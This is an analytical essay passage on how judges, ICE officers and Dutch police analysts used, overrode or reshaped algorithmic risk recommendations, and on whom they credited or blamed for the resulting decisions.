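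But the law also made judges consider the risk level. Any who had ignored it before would have received new information in June 2011, so the prediction theory could still explain part of the rise. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that cutoff changed the rate of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points after the law and by 7.9 points before it. If every judge considered the label afterwards, the ratio suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases.

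The remaining 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30 to 40% increase for these marginal cases. This range reflects only that correction, not the ordinary sampling error in each estimate, and it assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both lines. Even so, the labels would need to have a much larger effect than they seem to have to explain the whole result.

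Albright also looked at people whom judges could recognise as low risk without a checklist. They faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. The "low risk" label gave judges almost no new information about these people, yet lenient bail for the group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is strong evidence against the prediction theory, and such evidence is unusual. In David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, for instance, the scoring changed together with the recommendation.

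### Blame or something else

Albright shows convincingly that judges had control over their decisions and that the recommendation itself changed them. It is much less clear that it did so by reducing blame. The court records contain judges' decisions but not their reasons, and don't show what anyone discussed on the phone. Albright listened to eight sample calls that Kentucky had put online in 2019, but used them only to learn what information judges receive. The study includes no example of a Kentucky judge attributing a decision to the algorithm, the law or anything else.

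The evidence about blame comes from outside Kentucky. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only "because the law forced them to". This sounds like displacement, but if the law did force them, it was true. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. A school therapist described the discomfort of letting someone go when "this thing" has rated them high risk. The last two examples are about the danger of being more lenient than an algorithm advises, and following the Kentucky recommendation never meant doing that.

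The bail data can't show whether recommendations changed judges' decisions by reducing their blame, because a slightly different model predicts the same choice. Suppose the blame for a bad release stays at its full 2.0, but going against a recommendation adds a penalty of 0.6 for the judge, whatever happens later. Demanding money now carries a total penalty of 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, so she grants lenient bail, just as she did when the recommendation reduced her blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a theory of this kind, in which a decision-maker incurs a penalty for deviating from the recommended action. The penalty might come from fear of an audit. It might also be psychological, if the recommendation becomes the reference point and a bad result after departing from it feels like a loss.

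A Kentucky judge might have been reluctant to depart from lenient bail for several ordinary reasons. It had become the default, and departing from it meant giving a reason. That took only a few words, but the calls lasted just a few minutes, and people often stay with a default even when leaving it takes hardly any effort. She might also have thought that elected legislators were entitled to set bail policy and that she should go along with it.

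Or the judge might have believed that the law required her to order release. Albright describes the law as a recommendation, but under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' section on *Pretrial release and bail options*, if a defendant poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is not likely to be a danger, the court "shall order" release on the defendant's own recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment up front. The judge still has considerable discretion, because she decides whether the defendant meets those conditions. But a judge who reads "shall order" and orders release may only be applying the statute. If she said that the law required it, she would be attributing the decision to the law sincerely and almost accurately.

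The prediction theory could still explain some of the change. Kentucky's labels ranked defendants by risk but didn't show how likely a "moderate" defendant was to miss court. A judge who had assumed that moderate meant dangerous might have changed her mind when she learned that the legislature wanted such people released. This can't easily explain the rise among people with no record and a misdemeanour charge, whose low risk was obvious.

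That last group is hard to explain by blame too. A recommendation that cuts blame by 30% reduces a judge's worry much more for a risky defendant than for a safe one. The reduction was 0.6 in the worked example, but it would be only 0.06 for someone with a 2% chance of misconduct. If blame explained the change, few judges should have changed their minds about the safest defendants, but lenient bail rose by as many points for them as for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants generally. A fixed deterrent to going against the recommendation, such as having to give a reason or feeling that one is ignoring the law, fits this pattern better because it applies equally to every defendant. This suggests that blame wasn't the only reason judges changed their decisions. The argument isn't decisive, because judges may dread a single terrible headline out of all proportion to its probability, and judges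 who demand money from first-time misdemeanour defendants may not be typical.

Albright's replies mainly address the duty to consider the risk level, using the 80% estimate and the test on obviously low-risk defendants. The 2025 paper has little on defaults or deference to the legislature beyond the anecdotes. An earlier version, Albright (2024), included an analysis that the 2025 version drops. It found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mostly because judges with more Black defendants responded less to it. Albright thought that judges in more racially mixed places might see the recommendation as weaker political cover. That explanation would fit the blame theory, but those judges may also have disliked the law or had different kinds of cases.

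The main estimate in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* has also changed between versions. The 2024 version reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, another abstract gives 40%, and the April 2025 version gives 30 to 40%. The interpretation has become more cautious. The 2024 abstract referred to "reputational cover" and the 2025 one to reduced liability. In an undated abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, apparently the newest, Albright writes only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions" and work through preferences as well as predictions. That wording allows for habit and duty as well as blame, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The paper was still under revision for an economics journal in December 2025, according to Albright's CV.

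### The effect fades

Megan Stevenson, the law professor who first studied the Kentucky reform, found a similar initial jump of 13 percentage points in release without money bail in the months after the law. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept in 2020. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, so the 50% figure is an average over the first two years and can't show how much of the effect lasted.

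The reform also did less to get people out of jail than the bail figures suggest. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years the overall release rate was lower than before the reform. More lenient bail doesn't produce an equal rise in releases, because many defendants who have to pay manage to do so, and some of those who benefited from the law would have got out anyway.

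Judges often overrode the recommendation. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, the median judge gave lenient bail, the default recommendation, to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges gave it to more than 70% of these defendants and others to almost none. This is compatible with the blame theory, since a judge who overrides the recommendation to be harsher takes little risk. But it means that the typical judge could have used the recommendation to excuse leniency and usually chose not to.

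If judges had followed the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, why they stopped is a little puzzling, because the law stayed in force and they could have kept citing it. Perhaps they found that voters blamed them anyway, so *s* was smaller than they had hoped. Or perhaps they focused on the new statute for a year or two and then returned to old habits, as Stevenson's remark suggests. Stevenson and Doleac had thought that mandatory risk scores could in theory give judges political cover for lenient decisions they already wanted to make. They contrast Kentucky, where judges must win elections, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints them. Two successive New Jersey governors supported bail reform, and the jail population fell sharply. New Jersey's reform was much broader, however, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the judges' incentives.

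Kentucky later began to release some low-level arrestees automatically, without bail, instead of only giving judges recommendations. In those cases, a judge could correctly say that the system had made the decision. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that automatic release cut the hours people spent in detention by 43% and increased missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points.

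### Are the overrides any good?

A judge may also follow a recommendation because she expects it to be better than her own judgment, and there is evidence that she often should. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city, the same one where they found that judges became harsher after a shocking arrest. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people.

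On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information that wasn't available to it. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

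Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed to measure only how well judges identify risky defendants, so their results don't mean that two-thirds of the median Kentucky judge's decisions were mistakes. A judge who wants fewer people released does no worse on that measure, and many Kentucky judges may have wanted this. They could accept the checklist's ranking completely and still think the legislature had set the cutoff in the wrong place.

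## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people on immigration grounds, changed its detention software so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone. Kentucky's legislature set its cutoff for lenient bail in a public statute, but ICE made similar choices inside a computer program, and researchers needed years of requests and a lawsuit to find out how it worked.

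By January 2013, ICE had introduced a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to advise officers whether to detain someone while an immigration court decides on deportation. The law makes detention mandatory for some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions or an existing deportation order. For others, ICE must decide case by case whether to keep the person in custody, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release the person on conditions. Detained people can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but the hearing may be weeks or months away.

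### From interview to recommendation

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool from more than 1,700 pages of scoring rules, training material and memos, most of which they had to sue the government to get. An officer first asks whether the person has a special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness. The program then checks whether detention is mandatory. Next it adds up points for criminal history, mostly from police databases, and rates the person's danger to the public as low, medium or high. It rates flight risk on the same scale, originally from interview answers about matters like family, a stable address and length of residence. The two ratings together determine the recommendation. The officer must agree or explain why not, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

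Officers and supervisors therefore control the output and some of the inputs. Headquarters controls the scoring rule and issued 19 versions of it between 2012 and 2016.

The Obama administration adopted the tool partly to limit detention to people who posed a real risk. But the list of possible recommendations shrank twice, as the table shows. Its last column covers people in the New York City area whom ICE was free to release and whom the tool rated as both a low danger and a low flight risk. The figures come from *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020).

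| Period | Possible recommendations | Lowest-risk people held without bond |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to February 2015 | Release; bond; detention without bond; supervisor to decide | 35–40% |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | Release; detention without bond; supervisor to decide | About 67% in 2015 |
| From 5 June 2017 | Detention without bond; supervisor to decide | 80–100% |

### How overrides became scores

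Officers disliked the tool's leniency, and ICE changed the scoring to suit them. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, which recorded whether officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool. Staff who disagree with a low rating usually want harsher treatment, while those who disagree with a high rating usually want more lenient treatment, so comparing the two rates shows which way staff lean. Under an early version, officers disagreed with 33% of low danger ratings and 18% of high ones. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, the figures were 20% and 2%. Officers disagreed less overall, but when they did, they nearly always found the tool too lenient.

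Koulish and Calvo then split the gap between the two rates into a part that differences between the cases could explain and a remainder, which grew from 4.7 to 9.9 percentage points. They call the remainder punitive bias. That is a strong name for whatever a model fails to explain, because the remainder would also include officers' responses to alarming information in the files if the model left that information out.

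Politics may have influenced how often officers disagreed with the tool. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers disagreed with 26% of low danger ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but with 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday. The paper's regression for the same weeks has a much lower average, 7%, so the size of the jump is uncertain. ICE had not changed the scoring rule that week, so if the jump is real, some officers were using their power to disagree for reasons that had little to do with the people they were assessing.

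ICE headquarters treated overrides as a fault in the tool. In January 2014 it sent field offices a memo announcing changes that would bring the recommendations closer to the decisions staff were already making, so supervisors would need to override them less often. ICE put more weight on criminal records, and fewer people got a low rating.

The February 2015 version went further, allowing drug possession, previously a low-severity offence, to lead to a medium danger rating and a recommendation to detain without bond. For flight risk, ICE dropped nearly all the questions about family and community ties and looked mainly at whether someone had arrived since January 2014. This followed the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities, which spared many long-settled families and targeted recent arrivals. In one more lenient change, minor traffic offences, such as driving without a licence,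 stopped counting towards danger.

The 2014 changes turned officers' preferences into risk ratings. Suppose that in 2013 the tool rates a man with a minor criminal record as low risk and recommends release. The officer would rather detain him, and the supervisor overrides the tool. After enough such overrides, headquarters changes the points, without any new evidence about whether men with such records miss their hearings or commit crimes. The next year, a second man with the same record gets a medium rating, which no longer carries a recommendation of release. His officer is content with that, and the override rate falls.

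The second officer may well believe that the tool has measured the man's risk. If so, the officer is sincere in saying "the assessment didn't support release", and fairly reasonable, because the screen shows a risk level without its history. Evans and Koulish point out that supervisors reviewing the ratings are in the same position.

ICE could defend what it did by pointing out that the tool left out relevant factors, such as threats to national security, and that a score may be wrong when experienced staff keep rejecting it. But the way to test the score is to check it against what people did after their release. Evans and Koulish asked the government for the evidence behind the risk factors and their weights, and it produced none.

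### The change of 5 June 2017

Soon after Trump took office in 2017, the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's record. The tool still recommended release for people with two low ratings. Koulish and Evans report that supervisors in New York overrode the recommendations for people with a low danger rating about 15% of the time in February and almost 40% of the time in May. In June, ICE removed the release option, and overrides quickly fell because the tool no longer made the recommendation that staff disliked.

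Koulish and Evans conclude that ICE's staff had again trained the algorithm. The evidence is weaker than for 2014, when the memo gave overrides as the reason for the change. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release option so that ICE's procedures would match Trump's executive order on border security, which called for an end to "catch and release". The supervisors may have been following the new president's policy a few months before the programmers did. That policy would then have led to both the overrides and the new software, and the overrides need not have caused the software change.

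The new version cut releases, with or without bond, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after 5 June, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The officers and the people they arrest should be much the same on either side of that date, so a sudden drop in releases is probably due to whatever changed that day.

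Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers rejected those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

Most officers who received a release recommendation had evidently not wanted it, so the new version only spared them from having to override it. They had little need to use an algorithm as an excuse for detentions they already preferred. But since releases halved, ICE staff must also have detained some people they would have released under the old version. The software changed those decisions, although everyone involved had the same formal powers as before.

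Hausman can't tell which part of the update mattered most, because ICE also altered the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to a supervisor. A referral leaves the choice open, so having fewer referrals could also have reduced releases. The comparison would also include the effects of any new instructions managers gave their staff in the same week.

Hausman suggests that officers almost never overrode a detention recommendation because they lack a judge's independence. A supervisor reviews every case, and an officer may take the recommendation as a sign of what management wants. Since supervisors were overruling more releases, that reading was probably correct. An officer who said "the system left me no choice" would be exaggerating, but the officer's superiors were applying real pressure.

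### Who named whom

The detention records show what officers did but not whom they held responsible. The public statements about responsibility come from ICE's press office, its lawyers and its critics.

In 2018, ICE spokesperson Matthew Bourke said that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers", according to ABA Journal. That is close to the formal position, although supervisors have the last word. But his statement omits the role of headquarters, which had just cut releases by half by editing the tool. Bourke did acknowledge the edit and said the tool could still recommend bond, though Koulish and Evans found no such recommendations in New York after February 2015. If anyone was displacing responsibility here, it was the agency, which was shifting it onto its own officers rather than the software.

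Some critics gave the software a larger role. *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, the New York Civil Liberties Union's summary of its lawsuit against ICE, describes a program that ICE uses "to decide whether someone should be released". That phrase leaves out the officer and the supervisor, either of whom could have disagreed with the program. The group still blames ICE, which it accuses of manipulating the tool, and another of its summaries explains that an officer has to override the recommendation by hand.

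The Intercept wrote that ICE's New York staff could "point to the oracular algorithm" to justify more detentions, but it quoted nobody who had done so. Staff would have had difficulty citing the algorithm to detainees. An NYCLU lawyer told The Intercept that ICE gave detainees a form stating only that it had decided to detain them, without their risk ratings. Immigration judges didn't see the tool's results either, according to Evans and Koulish. Judge Hall, in Esthappan's study, could cite a defendant's score to a victim, but ICE withheld its risk ratings from most of the people who might have demanded an explanation.

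ICE's records are therefore strong evidence that both headquarters and field officers retained control, but they contain no evidence that officers attributed their decisions to the tool. Officers might have done so among themselves or in their own minds. Finding out would require interviews with officers who detained people they would have released a month earlier.

### The lawsuit in New York

In court, ICE had a strong reason to insist that people made the decisions. In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE's New York office on behalf of two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui. The organisations argued that the office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required it to consider each person individually. Answering that the algorithm decided would have come close to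 conceding the case.

Its lawyers instead told the court that the tool left decisions "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". William Joyce, the office's deputy director, swore that it had no such policy and that it reviewed every case. Joyce attributed the lack of releases to the people ICE was arresting. Of 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 were of people with a conviction or a pending criminal charge. More people across the country were also missing their hearings after release.

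In his 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, federal judge Hellerstein rejected this account based on ICE's own data. Between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, the office released about 16% of people and set bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and set bond for under 0.1%. Hausman, then a doctoral student, had calculated these figures for the plaintiffs. Joyce's explanation might account for a low release rate but not for a sudden fall, because ICE didn't claim that the people it arrested had changed much around 2017. The evidence suggested that it was arresting more people without criminal records.

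Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, and ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. ICE also argued that the tool was leaving more cases to supervisors and that staff were departing from it more often. Hellerstein replied that neither point explained why releases had collapsed. If anything, both points weakened ICE's position, because the software could account for less of the result if staff were making more of the decisions themselves.

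Later in 2020, Judith Almodovar, an acting assistant director of the field office, testified that the office had made no substantive changes to comply with the order, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The lawyers said ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) covered only ICE's New York office and was to last three years, or longer if ICE failed to comply. ICE still denied ever having had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). According to The Bronx Defenders' later summary of the terms, the office had to consider release in every covered case, write down its assessment of each person, train its officers and send regular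 reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Officers in New York did not release more people once they had to record their own reasons and could no longer simply accept a recommendation. Between the settlement and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. Nearly all of that period fell under President Biden. Later in 2025, Hellerstein ruled that the office was violating the settlement, ordered it to work out a compliance plan, and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that it failed to comply.

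These figures suggest that the software only partly explains the 2017 collapse in releases in New York. Nationally, the new version halved releases, but in New York they fell by far more and stayed low for years under a court order and a second administration. The office's managers and officers seem to have come to treat detention as the normal outcome, and it isn't clear that restoring the old recommendations would have changed their minds.

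### Detention in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear which version of the tool ICE now uses, but its recommendation may no longer matter much for many people. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, ICE adopted guidance in July 2025 that treats a large group of immigrants as "applicants for admission", whom it must detain unless it grants them parole, a form of temporary release. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose precedents immigration judges follow, took a similar view in the case *Yajure Hurtado*.

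Federal courts have disputed this. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judge Says Detainee Bond Hearings Not Required* (2026) reports that in January 2026, after a district judge found that such people should get bond hearings, Chief Immigration Judge Teresa Riley told colleagues that they still had to follow the Board. A federal court's *Order Granting Motion to Enforce and Vacating Yajure Hurtado* (2026) threw out the Board's precedent on 18 February.

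An officer who accepts the 2025 guidance can tell a detainee in good faith that the law requires detention, without mentioning a score. The officials who adopted that reading of the law made the choice, as did those who removed the tool's release option in 2017.

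## Dutch police analysts who replaced the predictions with their own

Kentucky's legislature and ICE headquarters decided what their tools would recommend. In Dutch police stations, back-office analysts did this, though few people thought of them as decision-makers. They chose which of a computer's crime predictions to pass on to their colleagues, and eventually replaced the predictions with their own. Meanwhile, patrol officers came to trust the computer more than their own judgment.

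The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) estimated where and when crimes such as burglary were likely to happen. The Dutch police built it themselves and introduced it in one district in 2013. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes its use in a large city, based on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by the same researchers, covers 31 months of fieldwork. Waardenburg's doctoral dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), contains a longer version of the 2022 paper, based on 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. All names of police staff are pseudonyms.

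### From crime records to a heat map

CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and each day into six blocks of four hours. For each square it used about 50 variables. Some described the neighbourhood, such as family size, income and the distance to the nearest known burglar. Others described its crime history, such as the time since the last burglary. The data scientists combined them with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance that something happens. In its basic form,

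log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *p* is the chance of, say, a burglary in the square, each *x* is a variable and each *b* is its weight. The computer found the weights that best fitted three years of past crimes. If recent burglaries have a large positive weight, squares with recent burglaries get a higher *p*. A heat map then marked the squares above a threshold, in darker colours for higher probabilities.

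The police left data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, so it could flag a few streets on a Monday afternoon but not a particular person.

The map went to a department of about 15 analysts, whom the police called intelligence officers. Until then they had looked up crime numbers and suspects when colleagues asked, and one of them said the job was known as a shelter for officers with bad backs. Now they had to explain the predictions, for instance by working out whether poor locks or drug users explained a burglary hotspot. The data scientists didn't think the analysts needed to understand the model to do this, and one said that the analysts "just get the maps".

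### Messengers, interpreters and curators

Waardenburg describes three roles that the analysts took on in turn, the first of which was messenger. To prepare the weekly overview, an analyst selected every four-hour block of the week for each of four crime types, a total of 168 menu selections, and copied the predictions into a Word document. The analysts assumed that police managers would know what lay behind the predictions. The managers found the lists too long to use.

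The analysts then became interpreters, which meant learning both what the police wanted and how CAS worked. They managed the first by showing patrol officers printed predictions and asking what they thought. Managers told the analysts to provide as little as possible, and they cut the overview from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from 56 places to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. They added details of their own, such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, or a possible suspect.

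The analysts had much less success with CAS. It sometimes covered whole districts in hotspots, and it predicted car burglaries in places closed to cars. When an analyst pointed out one such place, the lead developer, Dennis, replied that it really was a parking area. The analysts asked which variables had produced each prediction, and one of them, Wendy, said even a top three would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables, but it didn't show which ones mattered in a given square. They maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning.

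That seems exaggerated for a logistic regression. One can compare a square with the average square, multiply each difference by the variable's weight, and sort the results to get a top three. The ranking can mislead, because the model may divide weight almost arbitrarily between two overlapping variables, and because the ranking shows correlations rather than causes. But the analysts would have learned more from it than from a red square. Waardenburg attributes their difficulty to the opacity of machine learning, but also calls CAS a relatively simple example of machine learning. Some of the opacity may have come from the data scientists' decision not to build the display the analysts wanted.

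The analysts eventually gave up on CAS and became curators. Rick, the head of their department, told them that human intelligence was by definition smarter than algorithmic systems. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that stored and sorted police reports and averaged the time windows of past crimes. The tool made no predictions, so the analysts made their own from the patterns they saw. For management meetings they prepared a single slide with a short, unsourced piece of advice, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain places. Managers often looked at their phones during the presentation and then followed the advice.

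### Two choices behind the slides

On 13 November 2017, an analyst called Louisa was choosing burglary hotspots for the patrols. CAS had produced four, two in the usual places and two in places that otherwise never showed up. She asked her colleague Ben, and they chose the two new ones because they thought officers would get bored if the hotspots stayed the same. Ben believed that variety made officers more likely to take hotspots seriously.

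An officer who went to one of these places could truthfully say that the computer had predicted burglaries there, but Louisa and Ben had chosen it over the other two. Waardenburg and colleagues don't report which of the four had the highest probability, so burglaries may have been just as likely at the places they chose as at the ones they left out. The choice may even have been sensible, if officers ignore a hotspot they see every week. But the model didn't include the officers' boredom, and the slide didn't show that it had influenced the choice.

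The second episode took place at a briefing in June 2018. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance. Louisa had then searched the police databases for someone who might be connected with it and added him to the slide by hand. Several officers objected because they knew the man as a much tougher criminal and thought it ridiculous to watch him merely for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link", and the officers accepted this.

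CAS could not have named the suspect. Waardenburg and colleagues argue that when the analysts added such details to the slide, the details appeared to be part of the algorithm's output. This is plausible, but the commander's reply doesn't show it, because the commander defended the slide by correctly naming a department of people as its source. The episode is good evidence that officers who knew the suspect deferred to someone else's judgment, but weaker evidence that they mistook that judgment for a computer's.

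### How officers came to credit the machine

The prediction map was too crowded and confusing for patrol officers to use, so the analysts had to select from it, using their own knowledge of crime and their sense of what colleagues would accept. They put the result on one slide, which had no room for the hotspots they had rejected or their reasons. The officers saw a specific place and time, and perhaps a face, and knew that the station used an advanced prediction program.

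The analysts' selection probably also improved the program's reputation. They distrusted CAS because they saw its mistakes every week, but they removed many of those mistakes before anyone else could see them. Officers who had never received a prediction of car burglaries in a car-free area had less reason to doubt the program.

Some officers were in awe of CAS. After hearing from an analyst how many variables it included, an officer named Michael concluded that "that machine must really be a monster!" Another officer, Harry, said that the local neighbourhood officer was somewhat subjective and had his own agenda, whereas the data might point to something completely different. Harry seems not to have realised how much of the advice he preferred came from an analyst's judgment.

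Managers made a similar mistake when burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, giving the learning algorithm much of the credit in internal messages. The station won a national award for the largest reduction. Waardenburg points out that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. If police work did cause it, the analysts deserved some of the credit for choosing and rewriting the predictions. People who name an algorithm only to avoid blame have no reason to credit it for a success, which suggests that the managers believed what they wrote. They may also have enjoyed the praise, since they had supported the new methods.

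The people who controlled the advice and the people who admired the algorithm were mostly in different groups:

| Group | What they controlled | What they thought of CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | The variables and the method | Believed in its predictions, even when analysts reported errors |
| Analysts | Which predictions to pass on, what to add, and later the whole recommendation | Trusted it less than the police databases |
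| Police managers | Where to send officers | Thought it gave direction to police work |
| Patrol officers | Little beyond how they carried out the task | Often trusted it more than their own judgment |

The housing caseworker made the choice herself and attributed it to the system, so she was misleading either the family or herself. In the Dutch station, the analysts made the choices and the officers attributed them to the system. The officers could be completely sincere, and no analyst had to lie to them.

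But some of the concealment was deliberate. Rick told the analysts that "we should keep these choices away from police management", because managers needed only a clear recommendation. By "these choices" he meant which tools the analysts had used, and he seems to have wanted to spare busy people the details rather than to shift responsibility onto CAS. The slides no longer mentioned CAS by then, but managers who didn't know the analysts had set it aside could easily go on assuming the advice came from it.

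It is less clear that anyone thought the algorithm had made the decision. Harry also said that he trusted "the people who really understand this", so he had faith in experts as much as in software. In one email, managers wrote that, based on the burglary predictions, "we have decided" to place a specialist team in an area for two weeks. They may have been wrong about where the advice came from, but they described the decision as their own. The two studies suggest that people sincerely misattributed the advice, but contain little about whether they felt less responsible for following it.

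The patrol officers also had less responsibility to displace than the managers. At first they could treat a hotspot as a suggestion. Later, according to an officer called Jay, they had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing. An officer who said "I was told to go there" would have been roughly right, though the instruction came from an analyst and a manager.

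### What the analysts believed

The analysts knew they were making the choices. One of them, Joey, openly trusted CAS less than the information in the police databases. Wendy said that patrol officers mostly didn't know what they needed, so she told them where to go when she saw a big problem in a neighbourhood. She also said that the analysts usually saw a problem first and then checked it with CAS, which supported their judgment. If they noticed only the agreements, they could not use CAS to correct their views.

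This resembles the way judges in Esthappan's study cited risk scores when it suited them, but the analysts' motive seems to have been recognition. Wendy was pleased that managers had begun to treat the department as a partner with "a seat at the table". The analysts had little to gain from saying that the computer decided, because it would make them look like the messengers they had been at the start.

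Waardenburg's evidence about these beliefs is fairly good. She sat beside the analysts for long periods, did some of their work and formally interviewed eight of them, about half the team. What they told her also matches what they did. She studied only one department closely, but at regional and national meetings she heard analysts from other stations say they too needed to replace the predictions.

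However, she describes no case in which the advice went badly wrong and someone asked who was responsible. Analysts who gladly claimed credit for their successful recommendations might have blamed CAS if a patrol had gone to the wrong neighbourhood while someone was robbed elsewhere. It is also unclear to what extent the analysts knew that officers credited the machine. The analyst who told Michael about the many variables helped create that impression, but she may only have been answering a question.

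### The end of CAS

More than 90 Dutch police stations used CAS by the end of 2017, and nearly all stations later adopted it. After an evaluation, the police decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the program's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly abandoned CAS, and a member of parliament asked the justice minister about it.

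In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a record of written questions in the lower house of parliament, the minister said that CAS had given probabilities for areas, never for people, and that police action had always required further information and human judgment. According to the Algorithm Register, staff combined the results with other police information to produce a recommendation. Neither description presents the computer as the decision-maker, but both omit how human judgment was exercised at the 2018 briefing, when officers questioned an analyst's choice of suspect and their commander told them that the department must have had a reason.

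The minister gave two reasons for stopping CAS. It was unclear exactly how much it had added to police work, although it had helped several teams, and the criteria the police had set for it no longer met current standards. Fixing the shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth.

The first problem would have been hard to solve at any station that worked like Louisa's. If researchers had compared burglaries before and after the police introduced CAS, they would have attributed the analysts' choices to the program, as the managers did. Checking whether the predictions came true would have measured the model's accuracy but not its effect on policing, because the analysts sent patrols to places they had picked themselves.

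## Probation and loan officers who adjust the inputs

When the Dutch analysts replaced a prediction with their own, the original stayed in CAS, where anyone could have compared it with the slide. But if a probation officer changes an answer on a risk assessment, the file shows only that she followed the score.

Officers' control is least visible when they exercise it through the inputs. Offices can count overrides, and even ICE's changes to its scoring rule produced memos and version numbers. But offices don't normally count how often an officer called a client's attitude "mixed" when a colleague would have called it "resistant".

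### One item in a points table

Suppose a probation officer scores a new client on a hypothetical five-item form. A total of 9 or more means high risk and weekly reporting, and 5 to 8 means medium risk and monthly reporting. The client has missed one of his first four appointments and apologised for it.

| Item | Possible points | If his attitude is "mixed" | If his attitude is "resistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
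| Previous convictions | 0–4 | 3 | 3 |
| First conviction before age 18 | 0 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unemployed | 0 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No fixed address | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attitude to supervision | 0–2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **8: medium** | **9: high** |

The officer thinks weekly appointments would interfere with her client's job search, so she chooses "mixed". The file shows a medium-risk client who reports monthly, as the tool recommends. If she had chosen "resistant" and then overridden the result, he would still report monthly, but the file would show a high-risk client, an override and her reason for it.

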